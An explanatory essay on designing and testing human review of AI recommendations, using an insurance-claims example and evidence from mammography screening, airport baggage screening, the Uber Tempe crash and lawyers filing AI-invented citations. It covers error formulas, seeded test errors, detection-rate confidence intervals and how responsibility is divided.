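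The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study was observational, and a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall. Showing that the AI caused it would require a randomised trial or the same pattern in many more hospitals. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they catch its mistakes.

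The two skills overlap, though. A reviewer needs a rough idea of what a kitchen costs to notice that an offer for a damaged one is too low, and people usually learn that by pricing kitchens. The claims company's current reviewers handled claims before it introduced the AI, but their replacements may never have done so. The detection rate the company measured this year might therefore be too high an estimate in three years, even if the software and workload stay the same.

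### Counting the errors that remain

The company can combine these effects in one formula. It needs three numbers: *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong; *d*, the detection rate, or the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and correct; and *f*, the share of right recommendations that reviewers wrongly override. The share of decisions that are still wrong after review is then:

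**errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The first part is the AI's errors that the reviewers miss, and the second is the errors that the reviewers add.

Suppose that 2% of the week's recommendations are wrong, and that the reviewers catch half of these but wrongly override 1% of the right ones. They miss 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and override 49 of the 4,900 right ones. With 90 hours of paid review, the company makes 99 wrong decisions instead of 100.

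An individual reviewer wouldn't notice anything amiss. Wrongly overriding 1% of good recommendations means making one such mistake in every hundred, which sounds careful.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which gets harder to achieve as the AI improves. If the provider cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the AI makes only 25 errors a week. Reviewers performing as before would catch about 12 of them and spoil about 50 good recommendations, leaving about 62 wrong decisions. Review that had been barely useful would now more than double the number of errors.

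Review can also work well. In the knee study, the AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings. The clinicians got about 67% of those right, and were wrong in only about 0.7% of the readings the AI got right. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an error rate after review of about 3.6%, compared with 9.1% for the AI alone and 12.8% for the clinicians alone. The clinicians had three advantages over the claims reviewers: the AI made more errors for them to find, they could see the whole scan, and they rarely rejected a correct answer.

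The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation replaces it with the right one. A reviewer who notices that a £2,000 offer is too low and raises it to £3,000 hasn't corrected the error if the repair costs £5,000. The company should count such a case as a miss, or record the size of each error as well as the number of errors.

### Why an override rate proves little

Most organisations don't know *d* or *f*, because measuring either requires knowing which recommendations were right. They do know their override rate, because the software records each change a reviewer makes, but that rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are thinking for themselves.

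Suppose three different teams each override 100 of the 5,000 recommendations, an override rate of 2%:

| Team | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds half the errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 2 | 98 | 196 |

The first team leaves no errors, the second leaves the number of errors unchanged, and the third nearly doubles it. All three have the same override rate, which happens to match the AI's error rate.

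A change in the override rate is ambiguous. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. A rise may mean that the AI has got worse, or that a manager has told staff to find something to change. A rate of zero over many months is more informative, but only if the company has other evidence that the AI makes mistakes. It then shows that the reviewers are missing them, but not what a better team would catch.

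The same problem affects data on the permission requests that AI agents make. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of these requests. Both rubber-stamping and attentive review could produce this rate, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The figure doesn't show how many of the harmful requests users approved.

Some users stop answering approval requests altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they watch and interrupt. They may well catch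 more problems that way than a beginner who approves every request, but finding out would require counting the harmful actions that each group let through.

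## Designing the review and testing it

Reviewers miss errors partly because of how their organisation arranges their work, which it can change. The EDPS lists a dozen assumptions about human oversight that tend to prove wrong. One is that experts will make up for a weak system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases, and its providers relied on oncologists to notice the errors. Many of those doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

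### Which claims a person sees

The claims company's reviewers can check only some of the 5,000 weekly recommendations carefully, so somebody has to choose which ones. Sending them only the cases the AI marks as uncertain could miss difficult ones. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand difficult cases to a person. The system may not detect that a case is beyond it, and it can hand over those it does detect only if somebody has built in a way to do so.

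*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In one version, the AI flags only 60% of the errors it could detect. In that version, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if staff check only the flagged cases, and 25 do if staff also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. A weakness of the combined approach is that flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, so if the person checking a flag fails to correct the error, nobody checks the case again.

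The claims company could therefore review all 200 denials that the AI recommends each week, plus 100 claims drawn at random from the 4,800 it recommends paying. If 30 of the week's 100 wrong recommendations are denials, those 300 claims will contain about 31 errors. The other 69 never reach a reviewer, so the company has to find them by supervising the system.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

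To counter automation bias, the EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own decision before the software reveals its recommendation.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean that the system is usually right or that officers rarely question it. If officers recorded their own assessments before seeing the system's, auditors could count how often they changed their minds and check whether they were right to.

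Hiding the AI's recommendation works only if the reviewer can't guess it. If the queue contained only recommended denials, the reviewer could guess it every time. With 100 recommended payments mixed in, the reviewer knows only that there is a two in three chance that the AI recommended denial for any given file.

Reviewers take longer when they have to reach a decision from scratch and then compare it with the AI's. If an ordinary careful check takes six minutes, this might take 12. The EDPS suggests this approach for tasks that aren't time-sensitive, which would include most insurance claims.

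### What the reviewer's screen shows

An explanation from the AI can make its mistakes more convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate.

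The EDPS still wants systems to give a rationale and a confidence score. A rationale is safer if it cites something the reviewer can check. For example, the screen might show that the policy lapsed on 3 March and the invoice is dated 9 March. A reviewer can then open the invoice and see that the pipe burst on 1 March, before the policy lapsed. If the screen shows only that the claim falls outside the period of cover, the reviewer has much less to check.

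Reviewers also benefit from knowing where the AI tends to fail. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades and using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points. The researchers studied how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, but frustrated reviewers are unlikely to stay careful for long.

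The company may have trouble getting a list of the AI's weaknesses. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that when a recruitment system relies on another company's general-purpose model, missing technical information can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system. The deployer should therefore ask for a list of known failures before signing the contract, and add any failures that its own overrides reveal.

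### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer

For critical decisions, the EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the first person's work. The two reviewers can work in sequence, with the second seeing the first's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided.

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors when working alone will both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are unrelated. If the second reviewer just trusts the first, the pair will still miss 30%. Most pairs probably fall in between, because a well-hidden error is hard for both reviewers to find.

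Different reviewers together can find more errors than the best one finds alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when any one reviewer's objection is enough to flag an error.

Parallel review takes as long as the first review, and somebody has to settle any disagreements between the two reviewers. The claims company could use it for the largest denials and for every claim on which the first reviewer overrode the AI. The second reviewer would get the file without the AI's decision or the first reviewer's.

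### Protected time

With 12 minutes for each claim, the three reviewers could divide their 90 hours like this:

| Work | Claims a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended denials | 200 | 40 |
| Recommended payments drawn at random | 100 | 20 |
| Second reviews in parallel | 50 | 10 |
| Test claims with known errors | 15 | 3 |
| Discussing cases, training and breaks | – | 17 |

A manager will be tempted to fill the last 17 hours with more claims. If a storm doubles the number of claims, the company should bring in help or let some of them wait. Otherwise the reviewers will spend six minutes on each claim instead of 12, and the company's organisational chart won't show that the review has changed.

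Performance targets can also leave reviewers too little time. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income data. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets prioritised volume over accuracy.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

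The EDPS suggests that operators may need to explain why they reject an output. If the company asks for reasons only when they reject one, disagreeing takes several minutes of writing while agreeing takes one click. That gives a tired reviewer with a full queue a reason to agree.

Requiring a short reason for either answer is fairer. The reason should name the evidence that decided the claim, such as a photograph showing old corrosion around the joint. At one minute each, reasons for 300 claims would take five hours a week, and that minute is already included in the 12 minutes. The argument for treating both answers alike is based on incentives, not on an experiment. Reviewers can paste in the same sentence every time, so someone should check a few of the reasons against the files.

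### Making it safe to override

Pressure on reviewers can be direct, as with the bans on overrides in some Polish employment offices, but it can also be subtler. Reviewers may hesitate to override the AI because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

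A claims reviewer knows that every overturned denial costs the insurer money. The insurer should therefore keep override rates out of individual appraisals and bonuses, and require a manager who reverses an override to record why. It should also compare the careers of reviewers who override often with those of reviewers who seldom do, because reviewers won't believe a written promise that overriding is safe if the people who do it stop getting promoted.

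With this protection, some overrides will be wrong, and the company will pay claims it could have refused. The second reviews limit that cost without putting the first reviewer's job at risk.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

Breast screening provides strong evidence that people and AI can work well together under a carefully designed procedure. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The randomised trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a procedure that used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and early results.

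Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10 (about 7% of the total).

The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more. It hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. But they could see the risk score throughout. The researchers wanted the score to influence radiologists, so that they would be more alert when cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms when it wasn't.

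| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

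In the AI-supported group, screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost the same number of false alarms. These early figures did not show whether the extra cancers mattered, since some cancers grow too slowly to do harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

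*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12% lower interval-cancer rate with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that the new procedure would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and it passed. The press release *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) presents the 12% as a reduction, which is more than the trial established. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

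The radiologists clearly weren't rubber-stamping. They had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in roughly the highest-risk 1%, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Several features of the trial would suit other work. The risk score determined how many people looked at a case, but at least one always did. When the software failed to analyse an examination, the woman got standard double reading. Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. The researchers followed the women for two years to find out what screening had missed. They also assigned women at random to the new procedure or the old one so that they could compare the two. The claims company could make a similar comparison by sending some claims, chosen at random, through its old process for a few months before switching.

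The workload would be harder to copy. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, which is roughly what the company's three reviewers face each week. A biopsy also shows more reliably whether a woman has cancer than an appeal shows whether a claim was valid. The trial tested the whole procedure together, so it doesn't show how much the hidden marks or the risk scores contributed. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

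Any organisation that routes cases by score also needs to know which cases get low scores. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening without AI. The software gave 69 of them a score below 10. In 21 of those 69 cases, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. If only one radiologist had read each file, finding those 21 cancers would have depended on which radiologist got the file.

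An update can also change the scores. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Even after an improvement like this, a threshold chosen for one version needs retesting on the next.

### How seeded errors work

A seeded error is a known wrong output that the organisation places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have long tested screeners this way, using a technique called threat image projection. Their X-ray machines add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should report the item, and a message then shows that it was fake and whether they caught it.

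Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so the fictional ones keep them looking and give them feedback they wouldn't otherwise get. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen again. In the United States, managers check the scores every month. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how officials also revise the collection of images. They may substitute a harder item for one that nearly everyone finds, and check whether an item that screeners often miss is unrealistically difficult.

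The claims company could start with closed claims that the AI got wrong and for which the company now knows the right answer. Someone outside the review team changes the names, dates and addresses, then adds about 15 of these claims a week to the queue at random times. The reviewer handles each one like any other claim. After the reviewer submits a decision, the software shows that the claim was a test, along with the right answer.

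The company should count an error as caught only when the final decision is right. A claims reviewer who writes "looks low" and approves the offer anyway hasn't helped the claimant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

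### Calculating the detection rate

Suppose the company seeds 60 errors over four weeks and the reviewers catch 42. Their detection rate is 42/60, or 70%. Another 60 errors might have given a slightly different result, so the company should also calculate a confidence interval. One standard formula, the Wilson score interval, works well for samples of this size:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

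Here *p* is the share caught (0.70), *n* is the number of seeded errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.688 ± 0.113, or roughly 57% to 80%.

To halve the width of the interval, the company needs about four times as many seeded errors. If the reviewers caught 168 of 240, the interval would be about 64% to 75%, but seeding 240 errors at 15 a week would take 16 weeks. Results for individual reviewers are even less certain. If one reviewer catches 14 of 20, the interval is about 48% to 85%, so the company shouldn't rank its three reviewers on a month's results.

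The 70% catch rate also applies only to claims that reach a reviewer. Of the 31 real errors in the weekly queue, the reviewers would catch about 22. The AI makes 100 errors a week, so review corrects only about 22% of them.

The difficulty of the seeded errors strongly affects the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that AI systems checking scientific papers generally found more of the seeded errors when the errors were more blatant. Suppose the claims company's 60 errors include 20 obvious, 20 moderate and 20 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch 19, 15 and 8 of them. If 70% of the AI's real errors are subtle, 20% moderate and 10% obvious, the reviewers can be expected to catch 0.7 × 40% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 53%, of the real errors. The company should therefore report the result for each difficulty level as well as the total.

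### Objections to seeded errors

Seeded errors may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the item looked wrong in the picture or because no terrorist would put it there. They judged 65% unrealistic when the item was on loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fictional items on average, and the researchers think such scores probably overstate how well people would detect real threats.

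They still consider the method useful, because screeners who do better on projected images also do better on a separate certification test. Scores can therefore help to compare people or designs even when the absolute figure is too high. The claims company can reduce the problem by using errors its AI has actually made. It should also include omissions, such as a missing page of the policy. Litvak found seven planted errors that every AI system missed, and all seven were pieces of information deleted from a paper. But a collection of known errors can't include kinds that nobody has discovered yet, so the company still needs to check random samples of live decisions.

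Reviewers may also recognise a test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs covert tests in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, officials told GAO that screeners did worse than they had with local testers. The officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret, and one smaller airport had struggled to find people its screeners wouldn't recognise. (The TSA has since taken steps to improve its covert testing, according to a later GAO report.)

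A team of three reviewers would soon learn to spot test claims made up by a colleague, so someone outside the team should prepare them. The company can tell reviewers that some claims are tests without saying which, and occasionally ask them to guess. If they identify tests much better than chance, or spend twice as long on them as on other claims, the detection rate overstates how well they review real claims.

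The most serious practical risk is that a test affects a real customer. Unlike a fictional gun, which disappears from the X-ray image, a fictional denial could lead to a letter to somebody with a flooded kitchen. The company should never put a wrong recommendation on a live claim. Each test claim needs a fictitious customer and a hidden label that blocks letters and payments, and somebody should check daily that every test claim that entered the queue has left it. The supervisor must also exclude test claims from the denial rate. Testing still has a small downside for real claimants, since it takes three hours a week that could have gone to 15 more claims.

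A testing programme can also lapse. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no projected-image results in 2013. Some new X-ray machines had the feature switched off because of software problems, and the TSA had no process for checking that every airport had submitted its results.

### What to measure, and when to redesign

The company should track four figures and decide in advance which results would make it change the design:

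| Measure | How to get it | Result that should trigger a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Seeded errors, by level of difficulty | The whole confidence interval is below the rate the company needs |
| Wrongful overrides | Independent second review of every override | Reviewers add as many errors as they remove, or more |
| Time per case | Software records, including the fastest decisions | Reviewers regularly decide faster than anyone could read the file |
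| Reversals on appeal | Appeals against denials that a reviewer upheld | A rise too large for chance, or repeated reversals for the same reason |

The company can calculate the detection rate it needs from the number of errors it is willing to miss. If it can accept five missed errors among the 31 in the weekly queue, it needs a rate of about 84%. The interval of 57% to 80% is entirely below that, so 60 seeded errors are enough to show that the design isn't good enough. If it needed only 75%, the result would be inconclusive and it should keep testing.

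Wrongful overrides are too rare to measure with a few test claims, so rechecking the overrides is better. Suppose the reviewers override 28 of the 300 recommendations, and second reviews find that 22 overrides were right and six were wrong. The reviewers have removed 22 errors and added six, wrongly overriding about 2% of the 269 correct recommendations in the queue.

The average review time can hide the worst reviews. A reviewer who spends 23 minutes on half of the claims and one minute on the rest averages 12 minutes, so the company should look at the whole range of times.

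Most people never appeal, so a low number of reversals is weak evidence that reviewers miss few errors. But with each reversal, the company learns of a real error that a reviewer missed, and it can add that error to the seeded errors it uses to test reviewers.

The company can also use the figures to decide what to change. If reviewers miss mostly subtle errors and work quickly, they may need more time. If they take the full 12 minutes and still miss them, the screen may not show the evidence they need, or they may need training on examples of the AI's failures. If their first decisions are right but they switch to the AI's wrong answer, more time alone is unlikely to help, and the company could have a second reviewer settle every disagreement with the AI. After each change, it should test reviewers with another 60 seeded errors. If the detection rate stays too low, the company should stop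 relying on reviewers to catch that kind of error, and either fix the AI or have people decide those claims without it.

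## Matching responsibility to control

The claims company's reviewers miss some of the wrong recommendations in their queue, and most of the AI's mistakes never reach them. Somebody has to answer for both kinds of mistake. The reviewer who approved the file is the easiest person to blame, but the reviewers didn't decide how many claims to check and can't change the software.

### Who answers for what

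The faulty update made the AI treat sudden leaks in older homes as gradual wear. Suppose a reviewer approves one of the resulting wrongful denials and the claimant gets a refusal letter.

The reviewer is responsible for that case. They should have opened the photographs, recorded the evidence that decided the claim and declined to approve it if they couldn't tell whether it was valid. A reviewer who had 12 minutes and clicked "approve" after five seconds can fairly be blamed, but one whose queue allowed only 65 seconds is mostly not at fault. That second reviewer should still have told somebody that they couldn't do the job properly.

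The system owner is accountable for the rise in denials, because no reviewer could have noticed it, while the owner had the figures and could stop the software. If the owner saw four weeks of those figures and did nothing for another month, the later denials are mainly the owner's responsibility.

An executive answers for resources, including staffing. Giving three people 5,000 claims to review is a staffing decision, even if nobody thought of it as one. If the system owner asked for more reviewers and the executive refused, the executive should answer for the errors that more reviewers would probably have caught.

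The provider is responsible for the design. It should have tested the update on claims from older homes and told the company what had changed. The company shares the responsibility if it had its own past claims and didn't run them through the new version.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes a similar division for American courts. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both would have to monitor the systems and report failures. The proposal builds on the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the size of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

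For example, suppose one update in five has a serious fault, and each fault causes 40 wrongful denials worth £3,000 apiece. The expected loss is 0.2 × £120,000, or £24,000 per update. If testing an update on old claims would cost the provider £5,000 and prevent that loss, skipping the test would be negligent.

Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent when its AI causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard. The presumption would help claimants, who can't inspect the software. The exception worries me, because a developer could have all the right documents for an update that doesn't work.

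The claimant shouldn't have to work out who was at fault. The company owes her a fresh decision either way, and it can argue with the provider about fault afterwards.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even though they had limited control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

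One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a key tank, and the reading the operators used instead was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, yet left the reactor running.

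Rules can also direct blame to the operator. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the plane than flying it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. By the certification standard, the autopilot had worked correctly, so the failure could only be the pilots'.

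Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating, which is usually deliberate, because a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it.

Human operators aren't blamed for every accident involving an automated system. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction unless patients told them they were in pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrongful insurance denials come to light slowly too, which may spare claims reviewers from public blame, but a manager can still look up who approved the file and blame that reviewer.

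### What happened in Tempe

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, but wrote before federal investigators had finished their work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes, without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was the operator at the wheel.

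| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
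| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings, although it trained its operators to look out for them. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing violent braking, and the software didn't warn the operator when the delay began.

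A television show was streaming on Vasquez's personal phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put the phone. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she was instead reading work messages on another phone while her personal phone played the show on the passenger seat.

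The alarm came too late for Vasquez to take over, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez therefore had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were acting on a false reading.

But she had no control over the conditions that made her inattention so dangerous. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its own braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. (Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.)

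About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety department. Cameras recorded its operators, but managers rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

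The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It pointed out that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so Uber should have expected some of its operators to stop paying attention.

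Sheila Polk, a county attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In March 2019, she found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Her letter (Polk, 2019) doesn't explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

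Vasquez, the operator, was the only person convicted of a crime. But Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing there. Chiodo and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way.

Tempe is therefore a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have prevented the crash, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for it. But Uber could have made a similar crash much less likely, whoever was at the wheel. It did so after Herzberg's death by putting a second person back in each car, keeping Volvo's emergency braking on, and installing a system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds.

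### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Blaming the person who signs is easier to defend when a lawyer files a document with citations that an AI invented. Under US federal court rules that long predate generative AI, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, based on a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support. The lawyer can also look up every citation before signing. Checking that a case exists takes a minute or two. Reading it to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, but is ordinary legal work.

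In April 2026, even Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, got this wrong in an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case involving Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted the errors.

In a letter of apology to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich said that the firm had comprehensive AI policies and training requirements, but that its staff hadn't followed them. Mukunda (2026) writes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that a secondary review also failed.

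The firm can't easily argue that checking was impractical. Above the Law (2026) reports that Dietderich learned of the errors on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday. By then the firm had re-reviewed all its filings in the matter and found no other errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). If it could re-review all its filings in about two days, it could have checked one motion before submitting it.

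Responsibility can extend beyond the signer. Under court rules, a law firm is normally jointly responsible when one of its lawyers breaks the duty, which gives the partners a reason to make sure the second review works.

Judges have punished lawyers for invented citations since at least June 2023, when one in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. In July 2025, a judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring people. Mukunda reports that a database of invented-citation cases still grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in the year to April 2026.

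Sanctions have not reduced the total number of incidents, but they may still have reduced the risk in each filing that used AI. If lawyers and litigants used AI in 20 times as many filings as the year before, a 15-fold rise in incidents would mean that the risk per AI-assisted filing had fallen. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch more of them. Many of the entries involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of the earlier fines. A fair test would compare error rates among lawyers before and after their local courts began imposing sanctions.

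The claims company's reviewers also sign off on an AI's work, but they are in a weaker position than these lawyers. They cannot check a database to find out whether a pipe corroded slowly or burst overnight. A lawyer can usually ask for more time or decline to sign, while a reviewer with 400 files in the queue may be able to do neither.

### When everyone is responsible

Dividing responsibility among a reviewer, a system owner, an executive and a provider could let all of them escape it, because each can blame the others and be partly right. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and used the Therac-25 as an example. The technicians avoided blame, but so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to see what any one of them had done wrong, or to hold a particular person at the manufacturer to account.

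The UK's financial regulators try to solve this problem by requiring firms to name the people responsible in advance. Their Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since December 2018. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can punish that manager personally, but must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

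One case under the regime involved software from a supplier. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many customers then couldn't use them. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly. His duty was to get enough evidence that the supplier was ready, which he could do without controlling the supplier's work. An executive who buys a claims system is in much the same position.

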